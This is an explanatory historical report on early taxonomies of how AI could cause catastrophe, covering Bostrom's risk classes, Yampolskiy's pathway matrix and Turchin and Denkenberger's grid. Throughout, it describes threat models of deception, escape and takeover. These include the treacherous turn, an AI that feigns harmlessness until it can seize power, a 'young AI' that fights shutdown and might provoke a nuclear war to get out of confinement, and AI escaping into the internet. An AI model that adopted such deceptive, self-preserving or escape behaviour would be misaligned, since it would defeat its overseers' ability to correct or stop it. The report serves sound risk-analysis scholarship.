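# Early catalogues of the routes to AI catastrophe

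## What is a catalogue of routes to AI catastrophe, and why were they written?

Between about 2010 and 2019, a small group of researchers wrote papers, book chapters and blog posts that listed separate ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and sorted them under headings. This report calls these texts catalogues. Each entry is a route, meaning one sequence of events or conditions that ends in catastrophe, though the researchers more often wrote "pathway". Their threshold for a catastrophe was rough. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being across the globe and kill ten million people or more, and as existential if it threatens human extinction. Many writers also count as existential any outcome in which people survive but permanently lose most of what humanity could have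 achieved.

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who wrote more of these texts than anyone else, explained why he thought they were necessary in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. He wrote that most discussion of the danger had settled on one story: a research group builds a generally intelligent machine, which becomes far more intelligent than people, escapes from its makers, and takes over the world. He thought this could happen, but that focusing on a single story made people overlook the others. It also made it easy for critics to reply, correctly, that such a specific story has many details that could turn out to be false.

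### The standard story and its vocabulary

The story begins with the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI systems of the early 2010s were "narrow", so a program that could beat people at chess could do nothing else. Sotala and Yampolskiy defined an AGI as a system that would perform at or above the human level on a wide variety of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. They acknowledged that they drew a sharp line between narrow and general AI only for simplicity.

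Next the AGI becomes a superintelligence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023). The usual explanation of how this happens goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement, and use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A takeoff is hard if it is too fast for people to intervene and soft if it is slow.

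Trouble follows if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour does not match the values of the people it serves. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that indifference to human survival could be enough, without any hatred. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop its overseers from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

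An AI in that position has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers can still switch it off, and to turn against them once it is strong enough to win. This is called the treacherous turn. The makers may rely on confinement, which means limiting the system's effect on the outside world, for example by denying it an internet connection or having guards monitor everything it does. Writers on the subject often call a confined AI "boxed".

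The story ends when the AI gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to allow complete world domination. Sotala thought this threshold was too high for anyone who also worries about catastrophes short of extinction, so he added the term major strategic advantage for one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

### Chains and alternatives

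An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion needs every one of several claims to be true. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen treated the idea of a runaway in machine intelligence this way. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, separated three claims: (A) people will build computers of at least human intelligence, (B) those computers will rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence, and (C) the world will change beyond recognition as a result. The probability of the whole is

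P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and it can never be higher than the probability of the least likely claim.

An argument is disjunctive if its conclusion follows from any one of several claims. Now let A, B and C stand for three routes, each of which would end in catastrophe by itself. Then

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A and not B and not C),

which can never be lower than the probability of the likeliest route. Real dangers can mix the two forms: A and B together might cause a disaster, or C might cause it alone, as in the example in the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

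Overdetermination is the situation in which several routes would each be enough, so that blocking one does not prevent the outcome. A town below two failing dams will flood even if engineers repair one of them. In symbols,

P(catastrophe given not A) = P(B or C given not A) ≈ P(catastrophe).

The approximate equality is the strong part of the claim, because it holds only if B and C are likely enough to make up for the loss of A. A list of routes does not show that by itself.

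### The objection from the chain

The catalogues were written to answer the objection that, if the standard story is a chain of events, anyone with good reason to deny one link has good reason to deny the conclusion.

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI himself, made an early version of it in October 2010. His target was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000. In an essay on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He complained that he could find no clear argument for this belief anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

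- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

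Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one granted the premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible. Human values had changed for millennia and seemed robust to him. He expected gradual progress toward a machine capable of a hard takeoff, and had no strong sense of how such a takeoff would end. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he worried a good deal more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction, another route to catastrophe that would remain even if he was right to reject the argument.

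In June 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told a major SIAI donor that the institute's work would be useful only if a large number of questionable things were all true. He was talking about the value of a charity, a narrower question than the probability of disaster. He also conceded that any prediction can be rephrased to sound as if it depends on endlessly many conditions.

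SIAI's supporters already had an answer in the form of a disjunctive argument. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave three reasons to expect a hard takeoff: computers would be doing the research that makes computers faster; a small difference in brain design had made humans far more powerful than chimpanzees; and an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times more hardware. He called these "to some extent disjunctive" because any one of them could bring about a hard takeoff even if the others were false. A few years later, in a draft paper, Luke Muehlhauser of SIAI compared the intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen in many ways.

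In November 2011 a contributor to the forum LessWrong, where much of SIAI's following gathered, attacked this answer in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*. The contributor's example was a shopper called Mary. One can say that Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, or if she is thirsty, or if she needs a coffee machine, and the prediction then looks safe because any one reason will do. But she must also have money, and the shop must be open. A prediction is at most as probable as its basic requirements, however many reasons stand on top of them. For AI the hidden requirements were that AGI is possible and that it would improve itself explosively, and each of these, on closer definition, would break up into further claims:

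P(risks from AI) = P(P1 and P2 and P3 and P4 and …).

A sequel, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, made the requirements explicit. Fast self-improvement had to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building an AGI, and people had to develop AGI quickly. The sequel gave reasons to doubt each of these five requirements and concluded that the case was "strongly conjunctive", but it gave no numerical estimate for any of them.

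This criticism was fair, because Yudkowsky's three reasons and Muehlhauser's many paths all supported one step in the argument, the hard takeoff. They strengthened that step, but the argument still depended on every other step being true.

Sotala replied by offering alternatives to the links themselves. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), the first in a series of blog posts, restated the objection that the AI must escape, then grow powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone notices. Sotala answered that there were several pathways, each of which could be sufficient, and that "it is not enough to simply block one of the pathways". For instance, an AI could gain power gradually, without a hard takeoff, as businesses handed over one job after another. Somebody could also let the AI out, so that it would not need to escape.

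In a LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, one reader objected that Sotala had left out the ordinary things that go wrong in large software projects. The reader argued that an AI that tried to break out might crash or corrupt its own memory, giving its operators a chance to step in, so a successful escape at the first attempt was itself "highly conjunctive". Sotala asked whether the reader was assuming that only one AGI would ever try, that its creators would never release it, and that it could not gain control while still confined. The exchange shows how a catalogue could be used to make a critic spell out assumptions too. The strength of Sotala's reply depends on how likely those alternatives are, and neither he nor the reader gave figures.

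The catalogues were written to help find solutions as well as to answer critics. Sotala told the same reader that he was mapping the problem to work out what would happen if nobody intervened, and then to look for the points that were easiest to correct. Yampolskiy (2015) had a similar aim in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, since anyone dealing with a dangerous system needs to know how it became dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, took the length of their list, several dozen scenarios, as evidence that AI safety has no single simple solution.

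### The authors and their institutions

Five institutions account for most of this work. SIAI, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, was founded to build a safe advanced AI. By 2010 its stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2010). In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010), Sotala complained that writers on superintelligence tended not to explain how a machine would get there, and he sketched some possible paths. He later summarized Hanson and Yudkowsky's long debate on hard takeoff for MIRI's book of the debate, and he listed MIRI as his affiliation on the 2015 survey.

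His co-author on that survey, Roman Yampolskiy, is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The survey grew out of an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, who later wrote the taxonomy and presented it as the first systematic classification of its kind.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. Its people did more to shape the standard story, above all through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), than to list alternatives to it, but they had close ties to people who did list them. In 2012, the institute's Stuart Armstrong wrote with Sotala about the poor record of AI forecasts, and Sotala drew on the institute's work on confinement. *Superintelligence* appeared after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written their survey, and they apologised in a footnote for not having had time to take proper account of it.

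The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, applied methods from engineering. In a 2017 journal article, its co-founders Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew the routes as a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes through AND and OR gates. The Foundational Research Institute, which mainly aimed to prevent suffering on a vast scale, funded Sotala's 2016 series. At that institute, he and Lukas Gloor wrote a 2017 article on s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far.

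These writers read one another. Yampolskiy's taxonomy cites work that Alexey Turchin produced earlier in 2015, and Turchin and David Denkenberger later reviewed Yampolskiy's and Sotala's lists before adding their own. Yampolskiy also edited the book in which Sotala gathered his material into a chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019).

| Year | Author | Form | Organising principle | Intended reader |
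|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Sotala | Conference paper | Four kinds of advantage that an AI could have over human decision-makers | Philosophers of computing |
| 2015 | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Journal survey | Two lines of argument for the risk, then responses by type: societal, external constraint, internal design | "Newcomers and veterans alike" |
| 2015 | Yampolskiy | Conference paper | When and through what cause a system becomes dangerous | AI researchers |
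| 2016 | Sotala | Blog series | Ways to gain a decisive advantage; ways to gain autonomy | Critics of the chain argument |
| 2017 | Barrett and Baum | Journal article | Fault tree | Risk analysts and decision-makers |
| 2017 | Sotala and Gloor | Journal article | Ways in which superintelligence could cause or prevent s-risks | Researchers on existential risk |
| 2018 | Turchin and Denkenberger | Journal article | The AI's level of intelligence and type of agency | AI safety researchers |
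| 2019 | Sotala | Book chapter | Size of advantage, moment of turning, source of capability, way to autonomy, number of AIs | AI safety researchers |

Seven people wrote these eight texts, and Sotala wrote or co-wrote five of them. A route's appearance in several lists is therefore weak evidence that different people thought of it independently, since often the lists shared an author or one author had read the other's work.

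## Where did AI stand in lists of existential risks before 2010?

Before researchers listed the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, AI was one item in longer lists of ways the human race might end. The philosopher John Leslie drew up one of the fullest in *The End of the World* (1996). Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, copied out its headings in his *Times Higher Education* review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). The list has twenty-three numbered risks: seven already recognised, such as nuclear war and disease, seven natural disasters, and nine man-made ones. "Disasters connected with computers" is fourth among the man-made ones, between nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) and the failure of some other technology, perhaps agriculture, on which people had come to depend.

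That one line covered several dangers. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, an article published a month before the book, pointed out that computers already controlled nuclear weapons, to a degree kept secret from the public, and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He added that many AI researchers expected computers to overtake humans within a century. Several of them thought it might be good if computers then replaced everyone, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, however clever, and a world without consciousness would contain no lives worth living. When Leslie (1999) summarised the threats again in *Risking human extinction*, he named only the last of these dangers, the complete replacement of humans.

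He first guessed that the risk of human extinction within five centuries was about 5 percent. The "doomsday argument" led him to raise this to 40 percent in the article, and he settled on about 30 percent in the book. According to the argument, it would be a strange coincidence for people alive today to be among the very first humans, as they would be if humanity survived for millions of years. Their position would be ordinary if humanity died out soon, and the argument takes this as evidence that it will.

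Bracewell complained that Leslie had refused to combine his separate risks mathematically because, Leslie argued, the total could not exceed 100 percent. Actuaries routinely combine risks of death. If the risks are independent, they multiply the chances of surviving each one. Ten risks of 5 percent leave a survival chance of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, and adding more risks can never push the total risk past 100 percent. Leslie's 30 percent was a single judgement about all the risks together, so nobody could tell how much of it came from computers.

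Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave AI much more room. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) picked out three technologies as the great dangers of the new century: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a microbe, nanomachine or robot could copy itself and get out of control. None of the three technologies required rare materials or large factories, so individuals or small groups could do the damage.

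Joy expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot species would be a small step further. Such robots might outcompete people for energy and space. People might also come to depend on machines, a scenario he took from the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, or download their minds into machines and cease to be human. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of research. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that verification would be harder for technologies that companies were developing for profit. He proposed relinquishment for all three technologies because he saw the same danger in each, that they could copy themselves. A single machine with the wrong goals does not fit this account well,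 because it might never copy itself.

### Bostrom's four classes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) put AI near the top of its list. It used "existential risk" broadly, to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. It sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. It classed a stolen car as personal and endurable, and genocide in one country as local and terminal.

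Bostrom measured humanity's potential against "posthumanity", a society whose members have far greater abilities and much longer lives because of technology. In their work on the history of existential risk studies, Beard and Torres describe the field's first wave as based on a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, and Bostrom's four classes of existential risk support this description. In three of them, people or their descendants survive, and the disaster is that posthumanity never arrives or turns out badly.

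| Class | What happens | Entries that involve AI or uploaded minds |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or deliberate destruction | Someone shuts down the computer simulation we live in; a badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunch | Human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance of posthumanity | Only a footnote: a superintelligence holds humanity back |
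| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | An uploaded mind takes over; a flawed superintelligence takes over; a small group uses the first superintelligence to rule the world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value | Competition among uploads and machine intelligences erodes human values |

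Bostrom ranked the eleven bangs roughly by probability, as a starting point for discussion. The badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the end of the simulation, and just ahead of an engineered virus. He explained that the makers might mistakenly turn a subgoal into the machine's highest goal. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The simulation entry differs in that we would be the software. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours may be simulated, and whoever runs the simulation can stop it.

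The shrieks include three ways for AI or something like it to take over. In the first, a person's mind is uploaded, meaning that it is transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's workings. Faster hardware could start the upload on recursive self-improvement, until it was far ahead of everyone else and could prevent others from uploading. The world would then reflect that one person's preferences. In the second scenario, a superintelligence takes over and pursues goals that its programmers got wrong. In the third, the superintelligence works as intended, but the idiosyncratic or mistaken values of the few people who own or designed it determine everyone's future.

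The classes were hard to keep apart. In a footnote to the crunches, Bostrom considered a superintelligence that decided to hold humanity back indefinitely. He doubted that this was a crunch, because such a machine would probably be a form of posthumanity itself, which would make the outcome a shriek. (The footnote has "whimper" where the reasoning requires "crunch".) In another note he dismissed the story most familiar from the mass media, a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability, as extremely improbable.

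Nick Bostrom explained the whimper at length in an eleven-step appendix, which he called a suggestive narrative and not a proof. Uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly. Nothing guarantees that the activities people value, such as play, are the ones that best help them compete. Beings who spent resources on such "hobbies" would therefore be outcompeted by those who did not, and would die out unless someone enforced property rights almost perfectly. A society could protect them, for example by taxing everyone else, but societies that did not would outcompete it. The only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single independent authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

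So in this scheme AI could lead to several bad outcomes, but in one place it could also help prevent disaster. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people build defences quickly, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Bostrom classifies risks by their outcome, so risks with the same cause can fall into different classes. The same programming error counts as a bang if everyone dies and as a shriek if something impoverished survives. The shrieks also group together a selfish mind, a technical mistake and an ambitious clique, though each would call for different precautions.

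Nick Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, but he gave no figure for superintelligence. He described one way to estimate humanity's chance of avoiding disaster, which was to give each disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one. This works if each figure is the chance that the disaster in question is the one that destroys humanity. If the figures overlap, the sum counts some futures twice. Bostrom avoided this problem because he ranked the disasters without giving them probabilities.

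### Two views from outside the field

Bostrom (2009) counted "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk. Besides Leslie's, the books were by Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Richard Posner, an American federal judge. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave present-day civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner considered the risk of extinction significant but did not put a number on it. Both judged all the dangers together.

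Rees was the sceptic on AI. He placed Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, the best-known prophets of a technological "singularity", "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and compared belief in it to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was perfectly reasonable at the time, because the claims had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. Rees's pessimism came much more from biotechnology. A high estimate of total risk in these years is therefore not evidence that its author feared AI.

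Posner and Rees also made general proposals. Posner wanted governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, even improbable ones. Rees saw self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as a safeguard for the species. These would help after a pandemic but would be little use against a machine dismantling the solar system.

### Yudkowsky's two kinds of failure

Yudkowsky asked the narrower question of how an attempt to build a good AI could go wrong. He used the name Friendly AI for a system whose actions would, on the whole, benefit humanity. In 2003 he drew up a table of its failure modes. Turchin and Denkenberger call the table humorous but frightening in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*.

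*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection with a foreword by Rees, included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, alongside chapters on nuclear war, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky divided the potential failures of AI into technical and philosophical ones.

In a technical failure, the builders misunderstand their own system, so it does not do what they intended. Yudkowsky told the story, possibly a legend, of army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on their pictures but was useless in practice. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky saw the same danger in a proposal to teach machines to value human happiness by showing them smiling faces. He warned that a superintelligence trained this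 way might fill the solar system with microscopic smiles.

In a philosophical failure, the system works as intended, but its builders have chosen the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's example was communism, whose early advocates sincerely expected it to make people happier. Programmers with a similar conviction could build it into an AI that did enormous harm by carrying it out faithfully, and debugging would not help. Yudkowsky had already suggested a way around the problem, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he left open how much agreement would be enough.

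The two kinds of failure can occur together, and both have counterparts in the 2002 paper. The machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is a technical failure, and a world government founded on mistaken ethical convictions is close to a philosophical one. But Yudkowsky sorted failures by cause, which tells a builder what to check. His division covers only well-meaning people trying to build something safe. Someone who builds an AI to do harm has not failed in either sense, and the erosion through competition among many AIs that Bostrom had described can happen without any builder making a mistake.

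### What the lists left out

Most of these entries name a cause and an outcome without describing the steps between them. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might annihilate humankind "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He did not say how a program in a laboratory would come to control factories or weapons, or at what point its makers could still stop it. The exception is his appendix on competition, which includes steps where the outcome might change, such as the enforcement of property rights.

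Before 2010, no one worked out how the different routes to AI catastrophe combine. Leslie put weapons accidents and the replacement of humanity under one heading, though better missile safeguards would not prevent the replacement. Bostrom put a badly programmed superintelligence under two headings, though giving it the right goals would remove both dangers. Even then, the small group of owners he described could decide which goals were right.

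## How did Yampolskiy and Turchin sort the ways an AI could become dangerous?

In 2015 Yampolskiy asked how an AI system becomes dangerous, a question that most of the lists before 2010 had left open. He adopted Bostrom's definition of an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a computer risk that comes mainly from how clever the program is rather than from the equipment it initially controls. An industrial robot with a faulty arm can kill someone, but it is not an AI hazard in this sense.

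He arranged his answers in a matrix. The rows show whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment, and the columns show the cause. Three of the causes are external: people make the system dangerous on purpose, people make it dangerous by mistake, or something in its surroundings makes it dangerous. The fourth, which he labelled "independently", is internal and covers changes the system makes to itself. The table gives one of his examples for each of the eight cells, with his letters.

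| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | a. A programmer, tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | c. The builders copy the brain of an unvetted person, whose greed and envy gain a machine's power | e. Researchers extract an AI from a signal sent from space | g. A self-improving AI becomes self-aware and pursues its own goals |
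| **After deployment** | b. A hacker reverses a sign in the goal of a cancer-curing AI, which then tries to cause as many cases as possible | d. The AI mishears a command, as "recognize speech" can sound like "wreck a nice beach" | f. A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the AI friendly | h. The AI passes every test for years, pretending to be harmless, and then takes over |

The environment column partly collects cases that don't fit elsewhere. Besides the message from space, it includes uploaded animal minds and an AI that appears when someone runs "junk" DNA as a computer program. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, filled the cells with examples from machine learning but knew of no real case of an AI from such a source. The cosmic ray is less far-fetched, since radiation occasionally flips bits in ordinary hardware. Yampolskiy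 thought a flip in exactly the wrong place was very unlikely, but that designers should still guard against it.

Otjacques thought the matrix was meant to cover every path, however unlikely it is and however little damage it might do. A signal from space therefore gets its own cell, as do ordinary programming errors. Yampolskiy thought deliberate malevolence was the most important problem, and he called the usual film plot, in which robots become self-aware and rebel, probably the least likely path. But he gave no probabilities, and the matrix has no place for them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database from the 2020s, later adapted the matrix.

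### Where the cells run together

Yampolskiy admitted that a system could acquire dangerous properties both before and after deployment. He wrote that most of the problems he listed would fit several cells, and that he had put each where he thought it most likely to occur. He called the line between before and after deployment "very blurry" for a system that keeps rewriting itself. He suggested dividing the "independently" column at the point where the AI surpasses human intelligence.

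The rows have another problem, which he did not discuss. He defined them by when a system acquires its undesirable properties, but he listed undetected bugs and design mistakes under "after deployment", which is when they appear rather than when the builders made them. The same doubt applies to the AI that pretends to be harmless for years, because it may already have been dangerous before its release.

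One of the examples that Otjacques added raises the same problem. Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on road signs and showed them to an image-recognition system, which misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign under every condition they tested. Otjacques classed this as deliberate harm after deployment, which makes sense if one focuses on the attacker. But the stickers exploited a weakness that the system already had, so one could equally well class the case as a mistake before deployment. The remedy would then be better training rather than catching the people who alter signs.

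People may also disagree about whether a system is dangerous. Yampolskiy imagined one AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law and another that the West builds to enforce liberal democracy. Each works as its makers intended but looks malevolent to the other side. He listed both under mistakes, although neither group would consider its own AI a mistake. The case is close to what Yudkowsky had called a philosophical failure.

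### Turchin's maps and the grid of 2018

Before Yampolskiy published his matrix, Alexey Turchin had posted two lists online in 2015. One was a map of the "failure modes and levels" of AGI, and in the other he claimed to give 55 ways AI development could wipe out humanity. Yampolskiy described the lists as reviews of the undesirable behaviours an AGI could show at different stages of its development. He took several entries from the map, including an AI that kills people because human psychology makes its model of the world too complicated.

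Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, combined entries from the map and the matrix in a single table. The table's stages presumably come from Turchin, who had already tied each danger to a point in the AI's growth, since the matrix has no stages. They run from robots taking people's jobs, through an AI that hacks its way out of confinement and one that declares itself a world power, to an AI that sends copies of itself across the galaxy.

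He and David Denkenberger made this the organising principle of *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The rows of their grid give the AI's power, in three levels with sublevels:

- Narrow AI starts with the systems of the time and goes on to "robotic brains", such as those of self-driving cars and military drones.
- Young AI starts at human level and goes through the treacherous turn. The AI is then "jailed" while its creators still control it, and "hidden" once it has escaped into the internet but cannot yet take over.
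- Mature AI is first a singleton that controls the Earth and later a power that spans the galaxy.

The columns show whose decisions or defects lead to the catastrophe. People may make an error, intend destruction ("human terror"), or knowingly accept a small chance of disaster for the sake of profit. The AI may have bugs. Other columns involve both people and the AI. The AI's goals may be unrelated to human values, it may have misunderstood those values, or it may faithfully serve malicious people. A further column covers the interaction of many agents, as in an arms race, where each behaves rationally but the result is bad for all. The last two columns, which involve no agent, cover AIs that only give answers and disasters that happen because no AI exists to prevent them.

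Turchin and Denkenberger gave practical reasons for choosing these two axes. An AI's power roughly indicates how much time remains to prepare, and the location of agency indicates whom to target with preventive measures. Six of their cells show the range:

| Power of the AI | Whose agency | Entry | How it could lead to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, present-day | Human terror | AI in dangerous biotechnology | A biohacker uses narrow AI to find the most dangerous genomes and releases many viruses at once |
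| Narrow, robotic brains | The AI's errors and bugs | Self-improving ransomware | A virus extorts money and pays people to spread and improve it, until the system it builds pushes people out |
| Narrow, robotic brains | No agent: AI does not exist | Other risks go uncontrolled | Superintelligence arrives too late to stop thousands of biohackers |
| Young, jailed | AI with goals unrelated to human values | A disaster that helps it escape | The AI provokes a nuclear war, hoping that its operators will release it to help them fight |
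| Mature, singleton | The AI's errors and bugs | Halting | The AI that runs the world stops, and so do the infrastructure and brain implants that depend on it |
| Mature, singleton | Many agents | Cold war between two AIs | A hostile AI threatens to kill everyone unless a friendly AI gives way |

The entry on halting suggested that an AI might stop because it had finished its task or because an update failed. It might also reason that no observation can prove any goal correct, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and do nothing more. Turchin and Denkenberger cited Alan Turing's 1937 proof and concluded from it that nobody could predict whether or when an AI would halt. That goes further than the proof, which showed that no single method can decide the question for every possible program. People can still prove that some programs will halt and that others will not. Turchin and Denkenberger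 thought a late halt improbable in any case.

### Young AI and orphaned risks

Turchin and Denkenberger's main addition was the middle level, young AI. A young AI is somewhat more capable than most people and has begun to improve itself. It must fight for its survival, because its owners could switch it off and rivals could overtake it, and it has not yet had time to pursue its final goals. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expected an AI obsessed with paperclips and a benevolent one to behave in almost the same way at this stage, since both would first need security and power.

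They estimated how much time such an AI would have. They assumed that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI, and that all of them would succeed within two years of one another at evenly spaced times. The gap between one success and the next would then be

730 days ÷ 100 ≈ 7 days.

A week might be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive advantage, so several takeoffs could happen at once. The first AI's quickest way to stop its rivals might be to cause a global catastrophe, and with its limited abilities it would have to use crude means, such as a nuclear war or a simple bioweapon. On this account, a weaker AI could be deadlier than one advanced enough to build its own nanomachines, which could probably take over without killing anyone.

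The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Turchin and Denkenberger also counted about ten main players, and if only these could succeed, the average gap would be 73 days. The motive is also a problem because they noted that a young AI might need people to build its infrastructure, and even suggested that it might enslave some. An AI that still needs people to run the power stations has a strong reason not to kill everyone. They listed both possibilities without saying when each would apply.

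They called a risk "orphaned" if writers had mentioned it but current research ignored it. They thought risks become orphaned when others are more fashionable or when rival groups of researchers fall out, but they did not say which cause applied to which risk. The underexplored risks they named included viruses equipped with narrow AI, young AI, and wars between AIs. They worried most about the viruses and young AI, which were closer in time and which research on giving advanced AI the right goals would not prevent.

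A grid can reveal such risks because its empty cells prompt a search. The 2018 grid has eighty cells, arranged in eight sublevels and ten columns, and Turchin and Denkenberger filled twenty-six of them. They did not explain the gaps. The cell for human error while an AI is in hiding, for instance, might be empty because nobody had thought of a case or because they knew of no striking example. It is easy to imagine a case, such as a technician who dismisses the first signs of the AI's escape as a glitch.

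### One hacking case in both grids

Suppose a company sells an AI that runs household robots. A year later criminals hack it, and the robots injure people.

In the matrix, this is harm on purpose after deployment. The timing matters because the system was safe when the company released it, so more testing of its behaviour before release would not have caught the problem. The company needed to protect the AI while it was in use. If the criminals had instead bribed a programmer to build in a backdoor before release, the case would move to the pre-deployment row. The victims would suffer the same harm, but the remedy would include vetting staff and inspecting code.

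In the 2018 grid, this case falls under narrow AI, in the row for robotic brains and the column for human terror, which includes hackers. The AI's power matters here, but its release date does not. A system this limited cannot plan or resist a shutdown, so its owners can switch off the robots. If the hackers had captured a singleton, the entry would be "Evil AI", in the column for an AI that serves malicious people, and nobody might be left who could switch it off.

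The company may also be to blame. If its owners skimped on security to beat a competitor to market, the case fits the column for people who take risks for profit. It fits no column in the matrix, because the owners neither intended the harm nor simply made a mistake. Turchin and Denkenberger accepted that accidents usually have causes at several levels, from weak regulation to careless operators, but believed that most have one main cause, which prevention should focus on. Their own example makes this look doubtful. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, they first blamed the safety driver, who was not watching the road, but a few paragraphs later said the car's ability to recognise pedestrians clearly needed improvement.

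Their grid does not contain the information in the matrix, although they described the matrix as similar to it, with "lower resolution". The matrix's rows depend on whether the makers have deployed the AI, while the grid's rows depend on how powerful the AI is. Makers can keep a very capable AI in a laboratory or release a weak one on a billion phones, so knowing the row in one scheme is not enough to work out the row in the other.

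Both schemes include an AI from space, but they place it differently. Yampolskiy put a signal from space that carries an AI before deployment, because people receive an AI they did not build. Turchin and Denkenberger put an attack by an alien AI in the last row of their grid, where a mature AI that started on Earth meets a stronger one.

### Can such a list be complete?

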